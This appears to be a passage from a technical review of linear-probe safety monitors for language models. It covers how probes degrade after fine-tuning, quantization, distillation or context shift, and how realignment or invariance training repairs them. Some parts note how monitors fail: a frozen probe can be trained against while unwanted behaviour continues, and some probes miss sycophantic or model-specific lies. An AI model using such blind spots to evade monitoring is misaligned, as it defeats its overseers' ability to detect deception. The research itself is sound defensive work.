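Testing on separate prompts can also miss reversals in probes for other concepts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) trained probes to detect missing information in single requests, then used them without retraining to judge when a conversation contained enough information for the model to answer. In three of four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55. In 74% to 98% of conversations, they signaled that the model had enough information one or two turns too early, so an assistant relying on them would have stopped asking questions too soon.

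Probes retrained on conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, so a usable signal was present. However, a turn's relative position in the conversation predicts the label almost as well, so the retrained probes may partly detect how much of the task remains rather than whether information is missing.

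## After fine-tuning, distillation and quantization

In most of the experiments so far, the model stayed the same while its input changed. An operator who keeps using an old probe after the developer has fine-tuned, distilled or quantized the model assumes that the new model represents the concept similarly enough for a fixed linear classifier to keep working. Tsatsos calls this the preserved-representation assumption.

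Suppose a text has the activation x in the old model and x + δ in the new one. Its score then changes by w·δ, and the effect on the probe depends on how this number varies from text to text:

- If w·δ is the same for every text, all scores shift together. The AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold may fail, as it did in many of the updates that Shire and Kim tested.
- If w·δ varies at random, with no relation to the concept, it adds noise to the scores.
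- If w·δ is higher or lower on average for harmful texts than for harmless ones, it changes the gap between the classes, and the AUROC can fall a long way.

Small amounts of noise in a probe's scores barely lower its AUROC. If the mean scores of the two classes are 2 within-class standard deviations apart, noise with a tenth of that standard deviation lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.920, and noise with half of it lowers the AUROC to 0.897.

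A change of model is easier to handle than a change of context in that the operator can sometimes retrain the probe without collecting new labels. A harmful request is still harmful when another model processes it, so the operator can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and train on the results. This doesn't work when the label describes the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is lying, because the new model may behave differently.

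### Lost and moved signals

To see how much of a signal has moved rather than weakened after an update, we can calculate the share of the frozen probe's loss that retraining recovers:

recovery = (retrained − frozen) / (before the update − frozen)

For example, a probe might have an AUROC of 0.95 before the update. If the frozen probe now gets 0.85 and a retrained probe gets 0.94, retraining regains 0.09 of the 0.10 lost, so the recovery is 90%. A value near 100% means the signal is still there and has mostly moved.

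Duan found a median recovery of 98% across 42 cases in which the developer had fine-tuned or otherwise updated a chat model. In the coding experiment in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, however, recovery was only about half.

Training a model to lower a probe's score is a separate case. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) points out that if the probe is frozen, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

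### Quantization and small fine-tuning updates

A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16, so quantization adds a small rounding error to almost every weight.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the developer trains only 131,072 numbers. The developer can store this addition, called an adapter, separately from W or merge it into W. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantized W.

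Duan tested how such updates affect frozen probes in two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were logistic regressions on the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at six fixed layers from 4 to 24. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three LoRA adapters, merged versions of those adapters, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters trained the models to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests, or remove personal data from texts. With four monitors and five probes for each layer, this gave 2,520 usable combinations. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more in AUROC as a large drop.

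| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation for the contrast is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. In terms of w·δ, rounding errors would mostly add noise, while fine-tuning can shift the classes relative to each other. This is plausible, but Duan measured only the probes' performance and did not trace which directions moved.

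The 720 LoRA combinations come from only three adapters in each of two models, so the evidence is less broad than it looks. The merged adapters are the same ones, and they caused large drops in almost exactly the same combinations. But training the safety adapter with three different random seeds gave similar losses, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run.

Duan also concludes that quantization becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning, because QLoRA did the most damage. But the QLoRA row contains only safety adapters, while the LoRA row averages over three kinds, one of which, the personal-data adapter, hardly affected the probe for harmful requests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by training LoRA and QLoRA adapters on the same kind of refusal data, with 256 or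 512 examples, and testing probes on XSTest.

| Model | Quantization alone | QLoRA | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.023 to −0.036 | −0.093 to −0.098 | −0.080 to −0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.002 to −0.003 | −0.048 to −0.058 | −0.051 to −0.081 |

QLoRA's AUROC losses were no worse overall than LoRA's, so most of the damage seems to come from fine-tuning itself. Quantization alone did less harm, but its effect on the smaller model wasn't negligible. Most of that loss occurred at a single layer, so an operator should still check a probe briefly after quantization.

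### Why some monitors lose more

Duan's four monitors differed greatly in how well they survived the same updates.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in a text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

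The refusal-compliance monitor separates the unsafe prompts in XSTest from the safe ones. Despite its name, it is therefore another monitor for harmful requests and doesn't predict whether the model will refuse.

The fixed cut-off of 0.05 exaggerates the differences between monitors, because the same fall in AUROC means a bigger loss of separation near the top of the scale. Based on the median AUROCs, the personal-data monitor lost about 31% of its separation and the refusal-compliance monitor about 8%. That is a fourfold difference, while their rates of large drops differ sevenfold.

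Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data monitor is weak. First, whether a text contains a name or phone number is a narrow property, and the model may represent it along low-variance directions that fine-tuning can easily displace. Second, some of the adapters trained the model to handle personal data differently. The second reason can't explain much, because the monitor's AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of the three updates tested in a smaller experiment, including updates aimed at safety. Duan didn't test the first reason.

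AUROC also understates how much these updates degrade a monitor. Across all updates, the high-stakes monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points.

In a check of 12 combinations, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt. The losses are therefore not limited to the last token of the prompt, though 12 combinations are too few to say how much worse response probes generally do.

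### Predicting the losses

Duan also tried to predict the losses in advance from information such as the monitor, the layer, the purpose of the update, and how well the probe separated the classes in the old model. Duan compared these predictions with those from a lookup table of average losses in similar cases. The figures below are rank correlations between predicted and actual changes in AUROC, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

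| What was new | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One of the two models | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The last row is weaker evidence about a truly unfamiliar kind of update than the gap between 0.58 and 0.72 suggests, because Duan counts LoRA and merged LoRA as different families. When LoRA was the new family, the training data still contained the merged adapters, whose losses were nearly identical.

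The predictions are still useful for deciding what to check first. Duan ranked the combinations by predicted risk and checked the top 30%, which found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the comparison methods did. Duan recommends using the predictor only to order the checks, because a probe with a low predicted risk still needs to be tested.

### Batch size and numerical precision

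The same input can produce slightly different activations even when nobody has updated the model. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, while adding 1 and 1 first gives 258. The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, can change the order of additions and therefore the activations.

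*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how batch size and number format affect 768 probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri varied the batch size between 4, 8 and 16, used one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats, and compared how each probe classified the same example in two runs.

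| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, both runs have processed identical text, and the rounding errors almost never change a verdict. During generation, however, a tiny difference can determine which of two about equally likely tokens comes next, and the texts differ from then on. With bfloat16, changing only the batch size led to a different token by the 20th step in 25% of examples. With the 32-bit format, the generated tokens never differed and no verdict changed.

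Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because errors found only in one run largely offset those found only in the other. Changes from "no" to "yes" were about as common as the reverse, and the AUROC moved by at most 0.0005. The probe would look stable to an operator who checked only averages, even though a few users in a hundred would get a different verdict depending on how busy the server was.

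The tasks were easy, and few examples lay near the threshold. Khatri expects safety probes with strict limits on false alarms to be more sensitive. One format, float16, also failed completely. It can't represent numbers above 65,504, and the activations of Gemma-3-4B grew too large for it, so most of the stored values were unusable and no probe can work on them.

### From base models to distilled and chat models

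Distillation and instruction tuning change a model much more than a small adapter does. Tsatsos studied four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with their successors. The distilled successors were trained on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The others were the developers' own chat models. Tsatsos always tested the probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data.

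| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled | New probe, distilled | Old probe, chat | New probe, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes' AUROC hardly changed, but a newly trained probe did better than the frozen one in all eight successor models, by 0.006 to 0.033. Harmful requests had become slightly easier to separate, and the frozen probes missed part of the improvement. This kind of loss doesn't show up when a frozen probe is compared only with its own earlier score.

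The harm direction's rotation of 17° to 35° didn't predict the change in AUROC. If the rotation had been the only change and each class had been spread equally in all directions, the old probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models. They kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probes' weights. These estimates are uncertain, so the pattern is only suggestive.

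To check whether the harm direction rotated more than others during distillation, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The control directions rotated by similar amounts, and the one for prompt length rotated more than the harm direction in every family. Distillation seems to rotate directions in general, not just the one for harm.

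The transfer is less impressive if the probes mainly detect words. Such probes could easily survive an update, since a classifier that uses only the prompt's text gives the same scores whatever model the operator runs. The probes clearly outperformed a text-only classifier on XSTest, which counts against the idea that they mainly detect words. On OR-Bench, however, the Llama probe led by only 0.03, so its result there is weak evidence that a representation of harm beyond the wording survived distillation.

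The thresholds transferred less well than the rankings. The probes flagged 38–68% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful on the distilled models, compared with 29–42% on the base models. Yet the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets within one model. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

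Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, had earlier found that base-model probes only sometimes work on the chat version. Their probes predicted a number, such as the model's estimate of the substance-abuse rate in an occupation, from the model's activation after a neutral sentence about that occupation. They fitted the probes to the base models' answers and compared the predictions with answers they got by jailbreaking the chat models. For many attributes of countries and occupations, these probes did about as well as probes fitted on the chat model. They did worse for political figures and invented names. But the chat models' own probes often did badly in the same cases, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the direction differs between the two models.

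### Which stage of training moves the direction

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Later stages train it on preferences between answers or reward it for correct ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for evaluation awareness across these stages in two Olmo models. The directions in the post-trained versions had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosines with the base model's direction were 0.72 (about 44°) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34°) in the 32-billion-parameter one, so nearly all the rotation happened during supervised fine-tuning.

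This fits Tsatsos's preliminary test of models trained from the same kinds of base by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', with an average cosine of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The old probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because models that have hardly changed can't show whether probes still work after larger changes. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, since the coding experiment in *Decodable In-Context State* found a large loss during such training.

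### Why Duan and Tsatsos got different results

Duan found large drops in nearly half of the fine-tuned combinations, while Tsatsos found almost no loss of AUROC after much heavier training. The two studies differ in several ways, and other experiments provide evidence about some of these differences.

| Difference | Duan | Tsatsos | Does it explain the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Four monitors | Harmful requests in XSTest | Partly; tested |
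| Token | Last token of the chat prompt | Average of last eight tokens of the raw prompt | Probably; tested on another concept |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | Layer with the best score | Probably not; tested |
| Update | Small adapters on chat models | Distillation or instruction tuning of base models | Possibly; not tested |

Duan's most stable monitor and Tsatsos's probes both used XSTest, but the dataset alone can't explain their stability. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and read the same six layers as Duan, yet their probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 in AUROC after refusal training. They also used one of Duan's two models, Qwen2.5-7B, so the difference may lie in the data used to train the adapters, although nobody has tested this.

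*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that how well a probe transfers between model versions depends on which token it reads. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. When the probes read the tokens of the text, moving them between the two versions reduced separation by at most 0.15 on average, at any depth. When they read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer a question about the text's author, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9.

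Many of the probes on the text's own tokens scored close to perfect, which could hide small losses. But Laubrock found the same stability on short chat messages, where scores had room to fall and the largest loss was 0.16. At the last token, retraining the probes didn't fully solve the problem. In four of the six families, newly trained probes also did worse on at least one collection of texts after post-training, so the signal there had weakened as well as moved.

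Tsatsos's probes mostly read tokens inside the request, while Duan's read the token where a chat model prepares its reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at that token cluster by whether the model will refuse the request. Training a model to refuse more requests should therefore change activations there more than activations inside the request. This is an inference from three separate studies, and a direct test would probe both positions in the same fine-tuned models.

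**Layer.** The choice of layer can't be the main reason for the good results. Tsatsos chose the layer where a simple probe worked best on the base model, which might have favored stable layers, but a difference-of-means probe lost at most 0.030 at any layer of any successor.

The amount of training can't explain the difference either, because Bakker and Louizos caused larger losses with a few hundred examples than distillation did with 800,000. Perhaps brief training on refusals changes the harm direction specifically, while broad training changes many directions without pushing the classes together. No study has yet applied both kinds of training to the same model and tested the same probe on each resulting model.

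### Sycophancy and negation after post-training

Post-training can also change which contexts a probe works in, and retraining the probe on the old data may not reveal this. Ying and colleagues trained truth probes separately in base models and their chat versions, then tested each probe on sycophantic lies from the same model. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

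Each model had its own newly trained probe, so an outdated direction can't explain the drop. Post-training had moved sycophantic lies further away from other falsehoods. A developer who retrains a truth probe after post-training and tests it only on ordinary facts would find an excellent AUROC and could miss that the probe now detects sycophantic lies less well.

In the Qwen models, the effect appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalized large probe weights more strongly, so it depends partly on how one fits the probe. They suggest that the change could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but their comparison shows only that the change and the greater sycophancy occur together.

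For negation, Laubrock found a change in the opposite direction. Probes trained on simple statements about geography ranked negated statements the wrong way round in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, with separations of −1.28 and −1.43 (AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16). After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained in the same way reached separations of 0.69 and 3.05 (AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98). In both base models, a probe trained on the negated statements themselves was already perfect, so the signal was present before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brought the directions for plain and negated statements closer together.

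## Realigning a probe to a changed or different model

When an update has moved a signal without weakening it, an operator can retrain the probe by running the old labelled prompts through the new model. This isn't always possible, because the prompts may be private or another company may have supplied the probe without its training data. Realignment repairs the probe using only unlabelled prompts and a copy of the old model.

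### Mapping new activations to old ones

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and the new model and record the activations at the same layer and token. Each prompt gives a pair, x_old and x_new.
2. Find the matrix A and the vector c that bring A·x_new + c as close as possible to x_old, usually by minimizing the sum of squared distances over all pairs. A matrix and a constant together make an affine map.
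3. Score each new request by mapping its activation back and applying the old probe: w·(A·x_new + c) + b.

The earlier difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 0) and b = −4, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). If an update swaps the two numbers in each activation and then adds 3 to the second, the averages become (1, 6) and (1, 4), and the frozen probe gives both a score of −2. The map subtracts 3 from the second number and swaps the two back, which restores the old scores of 2 and −2, so the old threshold works again.

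The repaired probe is also linear, with weights Aᵀw and offset w·c + b, or (0, 2) and −10 in the example. If the map is fitted by least squares, training a linear model on the new activations to reproduce the old probe's scores would give the same weights and offset. The old probe's scores serve as labels, so no one has to label the prompts. But the repaired probe also learns the old one's mistakes, so if the old probe flagged harmless prompts because they contained alarming words, the repaired one will too.

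When only the model changes, every prompt has activations from both the old and new models, and the old probe has already scored the old ones. These pairs rule out a target with reversed labels, as long as the prompt's correct label is the same for both models. The earlier argument that unlabelled activations can't rule out such a target still holds when only the context changes, because a new conversation has no counterpart in the source.

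### Why an affine map might be enough

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a theoretical reason to expect an affine relationship. A language model multiplies its final-layer activation x by a readout matrix R to get a score for every possible next token. If two models with activations of the same width give identical scores for every input, then

R_new·x_new = R_old·x_old

If the columns of R_new are linearly independent, we can solve this for x_new:

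x_new = (R_newᵀR_new)⁻¹·R_newᵀ·R_old·x_old

The new activation is therefore a fixed matrix times the old one, possibly plus a constant if the readout has offsets.

An updated model's outputs aren't identical to the original's. The paper proves that nearly equal outputs imply a nearly linear relationship between the two models' representations, but only at the final layer. Most probes read a middle layer, where experiments are needed to determine whether an affine map is good enough.

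### Repairs after updates and further training

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Each combination of model, update and layer had one map, shared by all four monitors. In 105 of the 216 combinations, the frozen probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so none needed new labels.

The reported AUROCs after repair were much higher than the lenient criterion required, which was that a probe regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. The personal-data monitor, which needed repair in 51 of 54 combinations, returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The monitor for harmful requests reached 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

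Duan also ran two controls, and both made the probes much worse. One replaced the fitted map with a random rotation. The other fitted a map after shuffling the pairs, so that each new activation was matched with the old activation of some other prompt. The shuffled control is more informative because it leaves the two sets of activations unchanged and removes only the information about which activations came from the same prompt.

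These results measure only how well the probe ranks prompts, so the old threshold may still fail. A least-squares fit pulls predictions towards the average. If the map accounts for 81% of the variance in the old scores, the repaired scores have only 90% of the old standard deviation, so fewer harmful prompts reach a high threshold. Resetting the threshold using new harmless prompts corrects for this.

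Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that realignment also works after much larger changes. When training continued, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. Probes moved between models trained from different random seeds were also at chance in all six model pairs. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases.

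Dingeto also tried simpler maps on three of these cases. The best rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, recovered only about half of the loss. Maps that changed activations along one or four directions recovered almost nothing, while more general changes along 16 to 64 directions recovered nearly everything. Rotation alone would therefore have left these probes well short of their old performance, even though researchers often describe drift as rotation.

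The drift experiments used tiny models, apparently with eight layers and 256-dimensional activations, and apparently trained on stories made from templates. Seven thousand pairs are plenty for fitting a map in 256 dimensions. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so each row of the map would have 4,097 unknowns, and the same number of pairs would give a very noisy fit without a penalty on large weights.

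Realignment can't restore a signal that has disappeared. In another experiment, Dingeto trained models to make their activations resemble reconstructions based on text descriptions of those activations. Retrained probes could no longer find content that had been easy to detect, but the models predicted text as well as before, so an operator who checked only their language performance would have missed the loss.

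### Moving a probe to a different model

The map A can also connect models whose activations differ in width, because it doesn't have to be square. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such maps to move probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Without retraining, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

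Connecting ten models directly would take 90 maps, one for each direction between each pair. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connected each model to one shared space. They built the space from four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, froze it, and then added OLMo-2-7B using only unlabelled text. Because models split text into tokens differently, Kim, Mun and Han compared activations only where tokens from each model ended at the same point in the text.

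Probes for nine properties, trained on the four original models together, had an average AUROC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. Transfer to OLMo was weakest for bias, with an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.956 to 0.988 on the original models. Some tests were very easy, with AUROCs of 1.000 for mathematics and sycophancy on every model, so the probes may have needed to detect little more than differences in wording.

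Kim and colleagues had also excluded models that didn't align well. For each candidate, they mapped activations to a reference model and checked how often the nearest of 4,096 activations came from the same text. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and the rest scored 5% or less. The check needs no labels, so an operator could run it before trying to move a probe. A score of 5% is a good reason not to try, though a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular probe will work.

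### Describing examples by their angles to anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They choose a set of example texts, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe each new example by its angles to the anchors:

r(x) = (θ(x, a₁), θ(x, a₂), …, θ(x, a_k)), where θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

Here a₁ to a_k are the anchors' activations in the same model as x. The result, called a relative representation, has one number per anchor, however wide the activations are. A probe trained on these angles in one model can therefore run on the angles from another.

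Suppose the activations of three anchors in one model are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). A request with activation (1.73, 1) makes angles of 30°, 15° and 60° with them. In a second model, whose activations have three numbers, the anchors are (0, 0, 2), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 2, 0), and the same request has activation (0, 1, 1.73). The angles are again 30°, 15° and 60°, so the probe gives the request the same score.

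Rotating or uniformly scaling all activations leaves these angles unchanged, but adding a constant or stretching some directions changes them. Since rotation recovered only half of the loss in Dingeto's small models, we shouldn't expect the angles to match exactly in real ones.

Bakker and Louizos used 300 or 600 anchors. They joined the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so they didn't have to match layers between models. In the table, the trivia probes predict which answer option is correct, the safety probes predict whether another AI model labelled the reply unsafe, and the MATH probe predicts from the first 128 tokens whether the model's solution will be correct. "Transferred" is the average over all pairs of different models in each test.

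| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Angle probe, same model | Angle probe, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (trivia) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| MMLU (trivia) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 |
| TruthfulQA (trivia) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 |

Angle probes transferred much better than ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same width and depth, so an ordinary probe can run on either. But ordinary trivia probes moved between them had an average AUROC of 0.480, while angle probes reached 0.940.

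The losses are larger when the false-positive rate is fixed. At a rate of 10% on BeaverTails, average recall fell from 82% on the same model to 55% after transfer.

In a further test, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match 600 anchors between models using only the angles between them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. For models from different families, the rate was 5% to 10%. Different models therefore arrange the same texts in partly similar ways, but in practice an operator knows which anchor is which and doesn't need to match them by their angles.

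Angle probes also lost less AUROC than ordinary probes after fine-tuning on refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, they lost 0.001 to 0.012, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes. But these angle probes combined six layers, while each ordinary probe used one. Single-layer angle probes lost more than ordinary probes, at 0.065 to 0.130, so the benefit on this model may come mainly from combining layers.

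### Failed transfers

The poor average on TruthfulQA comes mostly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from other models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on that model, although a probe trained on its own activations did well. Similarly, MMLU probes from 8B and 70B models were at chance on a 1B model, whose own probe reached 0.682. In the opposite direction, a probe from the smallest model reached 0.948 on the largest, close to the 0.960 of that model's own probe.

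Bakker and Louizos note that probes transferred worst to models that often answered wrongly. Over 36 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of transferred probes was 0.976. This could be because a probe trained to find the correct option can learn to detect the option the model is about to choose, which is usually the same one if the model is usually right. Probes trained to detect the choice transferred almost perfectly. But Llama-3.2-3B chose the correct one of two options only 55.8% of the time, so detecting its choice would be of little use for finding the right answer.

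If this is right, the near-perfect results on SciQ and MMLU are weaker evidence for a shared representation of truth than they appear. They would mainly show that models represent their upcoming answers similarly and agree on easy questions.

### Labels that change with the model

Duan's four monitors all classify the text that the model reads, so the operator can check a repaired probe with the old labels.

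Labels for a model's own behaviour don't carry over from one model to another. Among solutions that reached 128 tokens on the MATH test problems, 43% of Llama-3.1-8B's were correct, compared with 85% of Qwen3-4B's, so the labels for "this model will get the answer wrong" must differ between the two models on many of the same problems. On the same set of BeaverTails prompts, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 2% to 12% across the six models in the main comparison.

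For deception, fitting a map can remove the difference that the probe should detect. Suppose a model is fine-tuned to deny something it knows, as in the gender experiment by Cooney and colleagues. When a user asks about it, the old model is about to answer honestly and the new one is about to lie. If such questions are among the unlabelled prompts, the map is fitted to remove this difference as if it were drift, so it moves the lie's activation towards the honest one. The repaired probe may then score the lie as honest. Leaving these questions out avoids this error, but then the pairs contain no information about how the new model represents the lie. Duan's repair test doesn't cover this case, because none of its monitors has labels that depend on the model's behaviour.

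The MATH results show that probes for a model's own errors can transfer. But on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model outside the original group, transferred probes reached only 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own solutions reached 0.787. Bakker and Louizos had to grade those solutions to measure this failure. About a hundred graded solutions would probably have revealed a gap this large, and a program can grade mathematics. Labelling lies is much harder, because someone has to establish what the new model took to be true.

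## Training probes for contexts they have not seen

Realignment helps when the model changes, but not when a probe is used on a new kind of conversation. A developer has to prepare the probe for that in advance, and most attempts either restrict what the probe can learn or change its training examples.

### A shared direction and one for each context

CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction), a method by Karlekar and colleagues, needs training examples from at least two contexts, which they call environments. Each example has a concept label and an environment label. For harmful requests, the environments are plain requests and adversarially framed ones.

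CARE learns one direction w₀ for all environments and another direction w_z for each environment z. It removes the part of w_z that lies along w₀, which leaves a residual r_z at right angles to w₀, and rescales w₀ and r_z to length 1. An activation x from environment z then has two scores:

shared score: s = w₀·x + b_s

combined score: c = w₀·x + r_z·x + b_c

If the shared weights w₀ are (1, 0) and the combined weights w_z for one training environment are (1, 1), the residual w_z − w₀ is (0, 1). With offsets of zero, the activation (2, −3) has a shared score of 2 and a combined score of −1. An operator can compute the shared score in any context, but must know which training environment the example belongs to in order to compute the combined score.

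Training minimizes cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression uses. It is large when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The "joint loss" is the cross-entropy of the combined score. The optional "environment signal loss" is the cross-entropy of r_z·x alone, which keeps the residuals from losing all information about the label. CARE averages each loss over the environments and adds the two with adjustable weights.

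A developer can also add a penalty that pushes the shared score to work equally well everywhere. If L_z is the shared score's loss in environment z, the choices are:

- V-REx, the variance of L_z across environments.
- IRM, the average of (dL_z/dη)² at η = 1, where η multiplies the score. This is zero only if no environment would benefit from a slightly larger or smaller scale.
- GroupDRO, the highest L_z minus the average.

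### A shortcut the penalties miss

In the main experiment on harmful requests, 95% of the harmful training prompts had an adversarial framing and 95% of the harmless ones were plain. Karlekar and colleagues reversed these proportions in the test prompts. The experiment on singular and plural subjects, described earlier for GPT-2, had the same design.

A probe that detects only the framing is right 95% of the time in both training environments. Its loss is the same in both, so the V-REx and GroupDRO penalties are zero. If its scores are ±2.94, the log-odds of 95%, the IRM penalty is zero too. None of the penalties discourages this shortcut. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors. If the framing had predicted the label 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, the losses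 would have differed and the penalties could have helped.

This probably explains why the three established invariance methods did little or no better than logistic regression on the reversed GPT-2 data. CARE's shared direction did much better on most of the tests. The table shows accuracy before and after the shift.

| Concept and model | Logistic regression | CARE, shared | CARE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
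| Grammatical number, Gemma-2B | 92.5% → 9.2% | 94.3% → 68.5% | 93.3% → 12.8% |
| Grammatical number, Ministral-3B | 92.9% → 7.2% | 99.0% → 79.4% | 93.3% → 6.1% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | 94.5% → 46.5% | 91.0% → 81.5% | 96.7% → 43.4% |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B, layer 15 | 94.1% → 37.2% | 93.6% → 51.5% | 94.2% → 47.3% |
| Toxicity, Ministral-3B | 78.4% → 72.6% | 87.2% → 79.0% | 79.8% → 73.2% |

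For toxicity, the environments are the groups that the statements are about. Statements about LGBTQ people made up 65% of the training data, and statements about seven other groups made up 5% each. In the shifted tests, each of the other groups in turn made up 65% of the data.

Karlekar and colleagues tuned every method on held-out data from the training distribution, not on the shifted tests, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But on Qwen, the shared direction's accuracy is near chance after the reversal.

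### When the environment must be known

The combined score uses more information than the shared one, but its accuracy often collapses after a reversal. A rule that gives every example the usual label for its environment would be right about 95% of the time before the reversal and 5% after it. The combined probe on Ministral comes very close to these accuracies, so it has probably learned this rule, which is easier to learn with information about the environment.

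To find out when the residuals help, Karlekar and colleagues added artificial concepts to real GPT-2 activations. When all environments shared one concept direction, ordinary logistic regression was 99.7% accurate on reversed data, and CARE did no better. When the environments had conflicting directions, logistic regression fell to 54.1%, while CARE's combined score with a V-REx penalty reached 96.4%. No single direction can correct for that kind of concept shift, but CARE can handle it because it uses the environment as an extra input.

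A developer can check which case applies by pairing each example with the residual from the wrong environment. If accuracy hardly changes, it comes mostly from the shared direction. If accuracy drops a lot, the monitor needs the correct environment for each example, so for adversarial framing it must first detect the framing.

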